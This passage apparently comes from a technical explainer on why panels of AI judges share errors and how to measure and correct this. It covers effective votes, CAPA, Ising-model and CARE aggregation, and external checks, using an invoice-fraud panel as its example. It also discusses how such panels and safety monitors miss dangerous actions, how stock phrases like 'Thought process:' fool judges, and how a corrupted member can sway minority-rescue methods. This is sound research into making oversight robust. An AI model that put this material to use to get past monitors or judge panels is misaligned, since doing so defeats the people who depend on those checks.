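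A committee of seven models needs about seven times as many model calls as one judge. The thesis estimates that running them in parallel adds only about 8% to the response time, so the extra calls mainly add expense. Fixed rules cost much less to run, and in Yang's tests, adding them to a group of judges also helped more than adding another judge. If only actions stopped outright count as caught, the rules caught 17 to 28 dangerous actions that three judges had missed, while a fourth judge caught between 0 and 13.

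Combining safeguards can also make people overconfident in them. Someone who multiplied the six success rates in the Vicuna experiment would have expected 14% of attacks to succeed, but 57% did. Similar overconfidence is possible when one model writes a program, guards it and tests it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that the same blind spot can then lead the model to introduce a flaw and miss it at both later stages. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques' possible failures are shared, though their analysis was theoretical.

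A safeguard can also look better than it is because of how a test counts uncertain cases. One judge in Yang's study referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. This judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals count as catches, fewer than any other judge, but 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure applies only where someone reads the referrals and stops the actions in time, and Yang had no data on human reviewers.

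## How can correlated errors be tested for?

Testers can check a panel for correlated errors by giving every model the same items with known answers and comparing the number of errors the models share with the number expected by chance. The items should resemble what the panel will judge in use. For the invoice example, they could be 1,000 old emails that the company has already traced to honest suppliers or to fraudsters. Testers need to record each model's answer, not only whether it was right, because a later step depends on which wrong answer it gave.

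Suppose two models are each wrong on 300 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.3 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 90 items, and chance would usually keep the count between 77 and 103. If both are in fact wrong on 180, the correlation between their errors is

(0.18 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.43.

When two models have the same error rate, the correlation between their errors is the rate of joint errors minus the rate expected by chance, all divided by the variance of one model's errors. If their error rates *q*₁ and *q*₂ differ, the denominator is √(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂)).

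Repeating this for every pair and putting the average correlation into the earlier formula gives the effective number of votes. For nine models with an average correlation of 0.43, that number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.43) = 2.0.

The margin of error can be found by drawing 1,000 items at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculating. After several thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. The interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of items but not from the choice of models.

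### Do the models give the same wrong answer?

Suppose two models both get the same 180 four-option questions wrong. If each chose at random among the three wrong options, they would give the same answer on about 60 of those questions. If they match on 120, they choose the same wrong answer twice as often as chance predicts. Yes-or-no questions don't need this comparison, because two models that are both wrong always give the same answer.

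When the number of options varies, Kim and colleagues calculate the chance level by averaging 1/(*k* − 1) over the questions, where *k* is the number of options. If half the questions have four options and half have ten, the chance level is 22%. Using the average number of options, seven, would give 17%, which is too low.

For a larger panel, you can measure the share of wrong votes that fall on the most popular wrong option and compare it with chance. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning about proverbs, reports shares of 65% in Arabic, 62% in Japanese and 53% in Amharic, and compares them with a chance level of 33%. That level is too low, because a few random votes rarely split evenly. If ten votes fall at random on three options, the most popular option gets 49% of them on average. Fourteen models took the test and did little better than guessing in Amharic, so about ten would have been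 wrong on a typical item, and 53% is only slightly more than chance.

*FinExam-10K* (2026) avoids this mistake by calculating the exact chance level for each item from the number of wrong votes. On difficult questions from professional finance exams, the median share of wrong votes that went to a single option was 92%, compared with 60.5% by chance. The share exceeded chance on 94% of the 369 items. This is strong evidence that wrong votes concentrate, though the questions as well as the models could be causing it.

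### What does each statistic miss?

Raw agreement rises with accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items. If each is right half the time, this will happen on 50% of items.

Error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced for comparing image classifiers with people, corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, where two models agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. The two models in the example are both right on 580 items and both wrong on 180, so they agree on 76%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, so their error consistency is (0.76 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.43. Error consistency equals the correlation whenever the two models have the same error rate.

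Neither statistic takes account of which wrong answer the models gave. Two models that are always wrong, but in different ways, have a perfect error consistency of 1. Goel and colleagues therefore developed chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, which has the same form:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

*A* is the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products, and then average over all questions:

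*A* = average of Σᵢ *p*₁(*i*) *p*₂(*i*).

Here *p*₁(*i*) and *p*₂(*i*) are the probabilities that the models give to option *i*. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. If a developer doesn't reveal a model's probabilities, the option the model chose gets 1 and the others get 0.

*E* is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

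*E* = *m*₁*m*₂ + (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) × average of 1/(*k* − 1).

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option. The first product is the chance that both pick the right option. The rest is the chance that both pick the same wrong option, assuming all *k* − 1 wrong options are equally likely to be picked.

In the example with four options, *E* is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If the models give the same wrong answer on 120 items, they agree on 700 items in total, so *A* is 0.70 and κ is 0.18/0.48 = 0.375. The table varies the number of matching wrong answers but keeps the number of shared errors at 180.

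| Shared errors with the same wrong answer | Raw agreement on answers | Correlation | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 180 | 58% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| 60 of 180 | 64% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 120 of 180 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 180 of 180 | 76% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

CAPA stays above zero even when the models never give the same wrong answer, because they tend to be right on the same items. For free-text answers, Goel and colleagues reduce *E* to the product of the two accuracies, since independent models would almost never produce the same wrong text.

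CAPA has weaknesses of its own. Its formula assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, so when two models choose the same tempting wrong option, that counts as similarity between them. The result also depends on the models' confidence. A model that gives 50% to each of two options on every question has an *A* of only 0.5 when compared with itself.

Correlation can also make a useless checker look useful when the two models differ in accuracy. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of items, and a weaker one is wrong on all of those and on another 30% of items. The weaker model never catches an error by the stronger one, yet their errors have a correlation of only 0.41, the highest possible with those error rates. A test should therefore also report how often the checker is wrong when the model it checks is wrong.

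Tieman and Markou take the items on which at least one of two models is wrong and measure the share on which both give the same wrong answer. In the four-option example with 120 matches, at least one model is wrong on 420 items, so the share is 120/420, or 29%. This equals the rate at which both are wrong on those items (180/420) multiplied by the rate at which their wrong answers then match (120/180). A designer can use the two rates to see whether the models fail on the same items, choose the same wrong answers, or both.

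### Nine judges, three data sets

Kohli applied this kind of procedure to the nine judges described earlier, using 1,000 items from each of three data sets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. The earlier result came from MNLI. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose between two possible explanations of a situation. For each item, Kohli counted the most common of the hundred human labels as right. Each sample contained equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement.

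| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes of nine | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Gap between prediction and majority | 22.0 points | 14.0 points | 7.6 points |
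| Estimated effective votes of ten people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

The effective number comes from the average correlation, which could hide large differences between pairs. On MNLI, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli also calculated the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations, which measures how much of the judges' total variation follows a single common pattern. For nine judges, it is 1 if their errors are uncorrelated and 9 if their errors are identical. On MNLI it was 4.17, and 9/4.17 gives 2.16 effective votes, almost the same as the 2.18 calculated from the average correlation.

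The eigenvalue check can reveal a bloc of near-copies. Suppose three of nine judges are identical and the other six are independent. The average correlation is 0.083, which gives 5.4 effective votes, but the largest eigenvalue is 3, which gives 3 effective votes. A large difference like this is a reason to look at the individual pairs.

Kohli simulated independent voters with the same error patterns as the judges to estimate how accurate the panel would be without correlation. For each judge and each of the three levels of human disagreement, a table recorded how often the judge gave each label when a given label was right. The simulation drew each vote separately from these tables and took the majority, 10,000 times over. On MNLI, the simulated panel was right 94.0% of the time and the real one 72.0%. The gap was still 21.9 points when Kohli built the tables from half the items and tested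 them on the other half.

The permutation test shuffles each judge's errors separately within each level of human disagreement, as described earlier. In 10,000 shuffles on MNLI, the correlation never reached the observed 0.391. The shuffled correlation averaged 0.060 rather than zero because all the judges still do worse on the items that people found hard.

The vote did little or no better than the best judge. It scored 0.2 points higher on MNLI, which is less than the margin of error. It scored 6.5 points lower on SNLI and 2.5 points lower on AlphaNLI.

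The judges were right 90.9% of the time on the 319 MNLI items where all nine agreed, compared with 63.1% on the rest. They all gave the same wrong label on 29 items, and on another 22 all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong labels. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item in 1,000.

The human figures come from drawing ten labels per item from the hundred that people gave. They are higher than the models' figures, but the comparison favours people. The most common human label is right by definition, so a mistake that most people make can't count as a shared human error. The human panel also has one more member than the model panel.

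Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature left the judges' effective number of votes on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the nine judges had 1.99 effective votes. The majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best judge.

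### Does a low effective number mean that the vote is useless?

A test should compare the majority with the best single member, because a panel with correlated errors can still beat all its members. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 configurations of judge models to check labels for online shops. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel did better than every individual judge.

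The effective number can also stay the same when the panel's decisions improve. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven judges decide whether programs were correct, then replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running part of a test suite. The effective number hardly changed (−0.04, confidence interval −0.10 to 0.02), but accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

The whole gain came from votes that had split four to three, because replacing one vote can't change any other result. These were 16% of cases, and accuracy on them rose by 11.2 points. Sorting the items by the size of the majority and calculating the error rate for each group can reveal such effects. However, 370 of this panel's 569 errors had larger majorities.

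The effective number also depends on what you ask the panel to reproduce. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same three tasks as Kohli. When each answer was counted as right or wrong, the models had 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges had. But when the models' votes were compared with the full range of human labels, the panels matched the shares of those labels about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, and the panels' errors were as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 people. The right-or-wrong measure is the relevant one for a panel that must approve or block an action.

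Some studies correlate votes instead of errors, which can mislead. Five perfect judges always agree, so their votes have a correlation of 1 and would appear to be worth a single vote, even though they make no errors. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) calculates from votes that 16 votes are worth 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones in predicting which version of a product will do better in a trial with users. Its more informative finding is that judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the actual results. Part of that difference may arise because the results are hard to predict, which limits how strongly judges can agree with them.

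### Further tests for the cause

Four further tests can help explain a high correlation. Researchers have published versions of three. The test with paired misconception items is a proposal, and so are the adaptations to the invoice panel.

**A control with no right answer (published).** Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had models choose a letter after reading random characters, so that knowledge couldn't explain any agreement. An adaptation for the invoice panel would keep the panel's usual prompt, replace each email with random characters, and ask whether the message is safe. It would record both how often each model answers "safe" and how often the models agree beyond chance. If they all answer "safe" 95% of the time, they share a strong leaning, even if Cohen's kappa is close to zero.

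**Removing one family at a time (published).** *DistressBench* (2026) uses three judges to grade models' responses to people in crisis. It recalculated each model's grade without the judge from that model's family. Removing a lenient judge lowers every model's grade, so the study compared each model's drop with the drop expected from removing that judge. No model had gained much from a judge in its own family, and the top model stayed first.

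Kohli removed one judge at a time, which raised accuracy on MNLI in six of nine cases. The largest gain, from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 1.3 points (confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6), but one result this strong among nine comparisons could easily be chance. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93, and the three most correlated pairs each joined judges from different families. Family was therefore a poor guide to which judges shared errors.

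One proposed test uses pairs of items that people find about equally hard, where only one item in each pair invites a popular false belief. For the invoice panel, the belief could be that a reply in an existing email thread must come from the person who started it. The test compares a single model with the majority, first on the items that invite the false belief and then on the items that don't.

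Voting may lower accuracy on the misconception items even if it raises average accuracy, as with the trap questions described earlier. The closest published work is *ADAGE*, which uses deliberately tempting wrong options, but its items have no matched partners.

**The direction of errors (published).** This test counts false approvals and false alarms separately. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 emails are fraudulent, and each of two models approves half of those and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. Each model makes 300 errors. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the models share about 130 errors, compared with 90 if their errors were independent across all the emails. The resulting correlation of 0.19 arises entirely because both models wrongly approve emails more often than they wrongly flag them.

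Kohli found such a leaning on MNLI. The judges chose "contradiction" on about half of the 51 items that all nine got wrong, though it was the right label for only 16.5% of all items. But the leaning can't explain all of the correlation, because the effective number was still between 1.85 and 2.40 when Kohli analysed each label separately.

For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from the predicted probability, which shows the direction of each error. The correlation between forecasters' errors needs a baseline, because two forecasters who always said 50% would have a correlation of 1, as would two analysts who always said Buy.

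### Labels and difficulty

Wrong or disputed labels can make models appear to share errors they didn't make, as with the faulty answer key described earlier. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 22 had no label chosen by at least half the human annotators, so some of those "errors" were reasonable readings.

You can check how much doubtful labels matter by repeating the calculation without those items. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, flagged 5.5% of its reference answers as possibly wrong. Removing them changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, so bad labels weren't the main source of the shared error.

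Researchers also disagree about whether to subtract the effect of item difficulty. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated each model's ability and each item's difficulty, and measured only the correlation that these didn't explain. Most of the original correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

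But they had estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the items it affects just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared nearly uncorrelated, and the correlation emerged only as they added models from other developers. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty and ability can explain away any correlation. They advise justifying the choice of models, items and baseline, repeating the test with several reasonable baselines, and investigating if the results differ.

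A test meant to explain why the models fail together should subtract the effect of item difficulty, preferably using a measure that doesn't come from the models, such as Kohli's measure of disagreement among people. But difficulty should stay in a prediction of how well a vote will work, because the panel will face hard items too.

The measured correlation can depend heavily on whether average errors are subtracted first. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, the errors in repeated estimates by one model typically had a correlation between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the data set. Subtracting the average error for each item and run reduced this to between −0.01 and 0.03. Both figures are correct, but only the higher one explains why averaging more samples helped so little. The runs also need to be analysed separately because some used different prompts,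 which alone could produce a correlation of up to 0.65.

### Too few errors, or the wrong items

Strong models make so few errors that a few items can decide the result. If two models are each wrong on 20 of 1,000 items, they would share 0.4 errors on average by chance, and each extra shared error raises the correlation by 0.05. If each is wrong on 300, each extra one raises it by only 0.005. If the strong models share ten errors because the answer key is wrong on ten items, those ten alone produce a correlation of 0.49.

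*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recommends using at least 1,000 items, with accuracy of about 75% and no more than 90%. Kohli's estimates stabilised with 200 to 300 items, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time. A model that is wrong 2% of the time would need 3,000 to 5,000 items to make as many errors. Choosing harder items reduces the number needed, but the result then describes only those harder items. Tieman and Markou had to leave the school mathematics set GSM8K out of part of their analysis because too few groups of five models all failed together.

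Results also vary between tasks. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the average correlation between 13 judges was 0.49 on two data sets and 0.71 on a third. In Shu's study, the correlation between the test-suite result and the judges was −0.04 on one set of programming problems and 0.31 on another, so the test suite looked independent of the judges only on the first set.

A failure to repeat a result can also be weak evidence against it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), three judges assessed claims with conflicting evidence and often picked a side when they should have reported the conflict. On one data set, the panel did this 4.7 points more often than a single judge. On another, the paper found no difference, but the confidence interval ran from −6 to 6 points, so a 4.7-point effect was still possible.

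Testing the invoice panel on old emails can therefore show how often the models fail together on past frauds, but not how often they would fail together on a message written to fool all of them. Measuring that requires new attacks aimed at the whole panel, and the company needs to repeat the test with new attacks whenever it replaces a model.

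## What can be done when the voters share their errors?

If tests show that a panel's members share errors, the designer can change the members, count their votes differently, examine the reasoning behind the votes, or bring in evidence the voters don't have. The first three generally work only if at least one model gets the question right.

### Choosing members for what they add

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) chooses panel members by mutual information, which measures in bits how much their answers reduce uncertainty about the right answer. On a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely, that uncertainty starts at 1 bit, and a model that is right 80% of the time removes 0.28 bits. Adding an exact copy of that model removes nothing more, but an independent model that is right 70% of the time removes another 0.08 bits.

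The method starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds whichever one contributes most, given the answers of those already on the panel. If errors don't depend on which answer is right, the contribution of model *j* to a panel *S* is

I(*Y*; *X*ⱼ) − I(*X*ⱼ; *X*ₛ) + I(*E*ⱼ; *E*ₛ).

Here I is mutual information, *Y* is the right answer, *X* is the models' answers, and *E* is whether each model was wrong. The first term raises the total for accuracy, and the second lowers it for answers that repeat the panel's. The third raises it for errors that follow the panel's errors, because a rule can allow for predictable mistakes. For the exact copy, the total is 0.28 − 1 + 0.72 = 0 bits.

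Turkmen and colleagues proved that if models err independently, the best panel consists of the most accurate models. They then tested models with correlated errors on 8,366 true-or-false statements made from medical exam questions. The best panel their method chose had five of the twelve available models and was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate models. But GPT-5-chat, the most accurate model, was wrong only about 16.9% of the time alone. Calling five models instead of one therefore prevented about six errors per thousand statements.

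Choosing models mainly for being different worked less well. A rule without the third term picked GPT-5-chat and then three models that were right only 66–71% of the time, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

Adding more models eventually made the panel less accurate. On general-knowledge statements from MMLU, the method's panel of six was wrong 14.1% of the time, but all 13 models together were wrong 17.1% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 alone (about 15%). The combining rule looks up how often statements with the same pattern of answers were true in past data. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, but the past data contained only 8,000 statements.

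Even with unlimited data, correlated models have an error floor. Turkmen and colleagues give each model a hidden score on each question,

√ρ *U* + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ,

where *U* is a random quantity that all the models share and ξⱼ is one that belongs to model *j*. Both follow the standard normal distribution, and the model errs when its score falls below a threshold. In a very large panel of equally accurate models, the individual parts average out and the shared part remains. The best possible rule is then still wrong with probability

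Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where ε is each model's error rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In the medical test, the hidden correlation ρ averaged 0.55. At that value, the majority vote has an error floor of 24% when each model is wrong 30% of the time, and 4.2% when each is wrong 10% of the time. ρ is higher than the error correlation used so far. At 70% accuracy, a ρ of 0.55 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.36, close to what Kohli measured for nine judges.

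Selection also requires thousands of marked answers, and the chosen panel suits questions similar to the ones used to select it. The models in a panel selected on last year's invoices may still share a weakness that nobody had exploited by then.

### Giving votes different weights

Once the members are fixed, a designer can change how much each vote counts. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive a rule they call Optimal Weight. A model with accuracy *x* on questions with *K* options gets the weight

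ln[(*K* − 1)*x* / (1 − *x*)].

With two options, this is the accuracy weight described earlier, and a model that is right 90% of the time counts 2.6 times as much as one that is right 70% of the time. With four options, it counts only 1.7 times as much. Ai and colleagues prove that no other rule is more accurate if the models err independently once the right answer is fixed.

Setting the weights requires knowing each model's accuracy, which normally has to be measured on marked answers. Ai and colleagues also propose Inverse Surprising Popularity, which needs only how often the models agree with one another. For each option, this method calculates how many votes to expect if, for each model, the other models had answered differently from how they did. It then picks the option whose actual votes most exceed the expected number.

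In one example, two models are always right, two guess, and the question has two options. When both guessers choose the wrong answer, the vote is tied. The two perfect models always agree, so if one had changed its answer, the other would have too. Under the rule, the expected vote is therefore 1.67 for the right answer and 2.33 for the wrong one. Both answers received two votes, so the right answer wins because it got more than expected.

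The same votes could come from a much worse panel. Suppose the two models that always agree are copies of one model that guesses. They would still match every time, and every other pair would still agree half the time. The rule would favour the copies as it favoured the perfect models, but it would be right only half the time. No method that uses only the votes can distinguish these two panels.

The gains on real data were small. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the strongest model from each of four families, with weights estimated from agreement rates.

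| Task | Majority | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between answers | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MMLU questions | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Who will leave a maternal health programme | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

Ai and colleagues extend their proofs to cases where models fail together because some questions are harder than others. But they assume that every model is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, however hard the question. This rules out the trap questions described earlier, on which most voters choose the same wrong answer.

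### Modelling the dependence

Other methods estimate how the voters depend on one another. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists use for magnets. For each possible right answer, the probability of a set of yes-or-no votes is proportional to

exp(Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σ *W*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ),

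where the second sum runs over all pairs of judges. *J*ⱼ is 1 if judge *j* votes yes and 0 if not, *h*ⱼ is the judge's own inclination to vote yes, and *W*ⱼₖ is the tendency of judges *j* and *k* to vote yes together. If the *W* values are the same whichever answer is right, the best rule is a weighted vote. If they differ, agreement between two judges is evidence in itself.

On a conference poster, Balasubramanian and colleagues show how this can reverse a majority. Two judges tend to agree when the right answer is "no" and to disagree when it is "yes". If both vote "yes" and a third judge votes "no", the majority answer is "yes", but the agreement between the first two makes "no" more likely to be right.

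In a three-judge example from the paper, judge 1 votes no and judges 2 and 3 vote yes. A rule that accounts for how each judge votes but assumes the judges are independent gives yes a probability of 96.8%. The full model gives it 3.8%, because judges 2 and 3 almost never both vote yes, and when they do, the right answer is usually no.

This is an extreme case. That set of votes occurs about once in 400 questions, and judges 1 and 3 are each wrong more than 80% of the time, so a plain majority would be right on only 16% of questions. Across all possible votes, the rule that assumes independence is right 83.8% of the time and the full model 86.2%. Ignoring the dependence lowers accuracy by 2.4 points overall, even though it reverses the verdict in this case.

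The method alternates between guessing the right answers and estimating *h* and *W* from those guesses, so it needs no marked answers. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested it with ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Majority | Weighted vote that assumes independence | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80.4 | 82.0 | 91.2 |
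| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5 | 69.4 | 79.2 |
| Is a summary correct? | 56.1 | 73.7 | 80.1 |

About half the summaries were correct, so a majority accuracy of 56.1% is little better than guessing. Most of the judges probably leaned towards the same verdict. The weighted vote accounts for each judge's leaning, which may explain its 17.6-point gain on these summaries. Modelling the correlation added another 6.4 points. The comparison leaves out single judges, so it doesn't show whether the Ising model would beat the best single judge.

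In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate an answer's quality from other features that sway many judges at once, such as its length. Their method finds patterns shared across all the judges' scores and normally treats the strongest one as quality. If length affects the scores more than quality does, the method will treat length as quality. When this is a risk, they suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to identify the right pattern.

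With 11 to 20 small open models as judges, CARE cut the average scoring error on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers, from 0.851 under majority voting to 0.623. Averaging the scores alone cut it to 0.686. On six tasks with two options to choose between, one version of CARE beat the majority every time, but the other did worse than the majority on three. On one of those, it scored 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for the majority and 69.5% for the better version. Without marked answers to test against, a designer wouldn't know which version to use.

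CARE also helped against a crude attack on judges, in which the attacker submits a stock phrase instead of an answer. The phrase "Thought process:" passed as a correct answer 67.4% of the time under majority voting and never under CARE. The word "Solution" passed 55.8% of the time under majority voting and still passed 37.1% of the time under CARE.

### Why do the results conflict?

Kohli tested older methods on the nine judges described earlier and found little benefit. One was Dawid–Skene, which estimates each judge's typical mistakes without being given the correct answers. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 10.5% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. On MNLI, it lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy never changed the score by more than 0.2 points.

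Part of the conflict comes from how the papers report their results. Kohli's 0.8-point gain on AlphaNLI is similar to the 0.5 to 1.5 points that Ai and colleagues report for their strongest models. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found little benefit from a weighted vote on two of their three tasks. The papers do disagree about methods that model the dependence between voters' errors. Kohli tried one that sets weights from the error correlations, and it closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

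The panels also differed. Kohli's judges had similar error rates on MNLI, from 28% to 36%, so weights based on accuracy were bound to be nearly equal. Ai and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of a stronger or weaker model from each of four families, and gained up to 14.2 points over majority voting.

Kohli argues that no weighting can achieve much when nine judges are worth only about 2.2 votes, and extends this argument to CARE without testing it. But this effective number of votes describes an equally weighted average and doesn't limit what unequal weights can do. For example, giving all the weight to the best judge would close 46% of the gap on SNLI, though finding that judge requires marked answers, as accuracy weighting does.

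The tasks may matter most. When judges share a leaning towards long answers or towards one verdict, it shows up across many items, so a method can estimate and remove it. A shared false belief may be undetectable, because the votes look the same as when everyone is right. Testing the Ising model or CARE on Kohli's votes would be the most direct way to settle this, but none of these papers does so.

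The assumptions behind a rule also determine which way it adjusts the votes. Ai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, their rule gives the right answer a larger expected lead than a plain majority does, while the "surprisingly popular" rule gives it a smaller one. But those assumptions exclude questions that most voters get wrong, which are the ones the "surprisingly popular" rule is meant for. Because the two rules adjust the votes in opposite directions, a rule that helps on ordinary questions can do harm on questions that most voters get wrong.

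This fits the polling experiments by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, in which weighting by expected popularity helped one model on BoolQ and hurt another. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) reports a similar problem with a rule that lets uncertain voters pass their votes to others. The rule's signal pointed towards the right answer on some questions but not others, and the paper found no reliable way to tell which without marked answers.

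### Looking at the reasoning behind the votes

When agents take turns on one solution, as described earlier, an honest agent can correct a mistake during the work. Two other methods examine the reasoning after the agents have finished.

Yang and colleagues present AgentAuditor in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. It breaks each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, producing a tree that branches where the agents differ. At each branching point, another language model reads the steps before the split and the next few on each branch, then picks the branch with the better-supported reasoning. Because it reads only these passages, it used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for a judge that read everything. Yang and colleagues also trained it on cases where right and wrong branches had varying numbers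 of supporters, so that it would learn not to pick a branch just because more agents chose it.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines how models behave in a debate. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions and debated each for two rounds. They ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these. A set of decision trees then learned from 22 features when to overturn the majority. The features include whether the minority kept its position, whether it brought new arguments, and how many models switched sides without giving a reason.

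A method that can rescue a correct minority can also overturn a correct majority. The table shows how often each happens, in per cent. The figures for He and colleagues cover only split votes, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Method | Correct minorities rescued | Correct majorities lost |
|---|---|---|
| AgentAuditor, school mathematics | 65.4 | 2.7 |
| Judge reading all the working, school mathematics | 6.7 | 10.4 |
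| AgentAuditor, competition mathematics | 81.8 | 8.3 |
| Judge reading all the working, competition mathematics | 72.7 | 16.7 |
| Minority Sentinel, six benchmarks | 22.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o judging the debates, six benchmarks | 40.0 | 18.4 |

GPT-4o correctly replaced the majority's answer with the minority's 70 times, compared with 39 for Minority Sentinel. But it also made 94 wrong changes, and so did more harm than good, because the majority was right almost three times as often as the minority. Minority Sentinel made only 9 wrong changes and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points.

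Some of that gain may be luck. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored, and they acknowledge the risk of overfitting. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points. The trees also need labelled debates for training, and 8 of the 22 features come from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments.

AgentAuditor's gains were smaller with stronger agents. On school mathematics, it added 3.3 to 4.1 points with a small Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with the stronger Qwen-7B. It also can't find an answer that no agent gave. On competition mathematics, it raised the accuracy of a debating panel from 19.3% to only 24.7%. If the rescue rates in the table applied to that panel, no agent was right on roughly 70% of the questions.

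Both methods also give an attacker a new target. A corrupted member can hold its position through every round and keep producing new arguments, and Minority Sentinel can count both in a minority's favour. Under a plain majority vote, that member would have only one vote.

### Evidence from outside the panel

When every voter makes the same mistake, correcting it requires evidence other than their opinions. Different kinds of checks can answer different questions and can fail in different ways.

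| Check | What it can settle | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | whether a program works on the tested inputs | the fault appears only on other inputs |
| Proof checker | whether every step of a formal proof is valid | the formal statement isn't the one people meant |
| Retrieved document | a fact that the models don't know | the document is wrong, or an attacker planted it |
| Fixed rule or database lookup | whether an account number matches the company's records | the records are out of date, or no rule covers the case |
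| Person | a question of judgement, or a fact that a phone call can confirm | the check is slow, or the same forgery fools the person |

A decisive check should be able to overrule the vote, however many models agree. If five models approve a fraudulent invoice and a database lookup shows that the account number is wrong, the lookup should block the payment rather than count as a sixth vote, because it would be outvoted five to one.

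Weaker checks can still contribute to a score. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 small programs that rate answers on qualities such as structure and readability, then used marked answers to choose which programs to add to the panel of models. With eight programs added, CARE's scoring error was 15.2% lower than majority voting's. A program applies the same test every time and doesn't respond to persuasion, though it can inherit a misconception from the model that wrote it.

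### Checking unanimous verdicts

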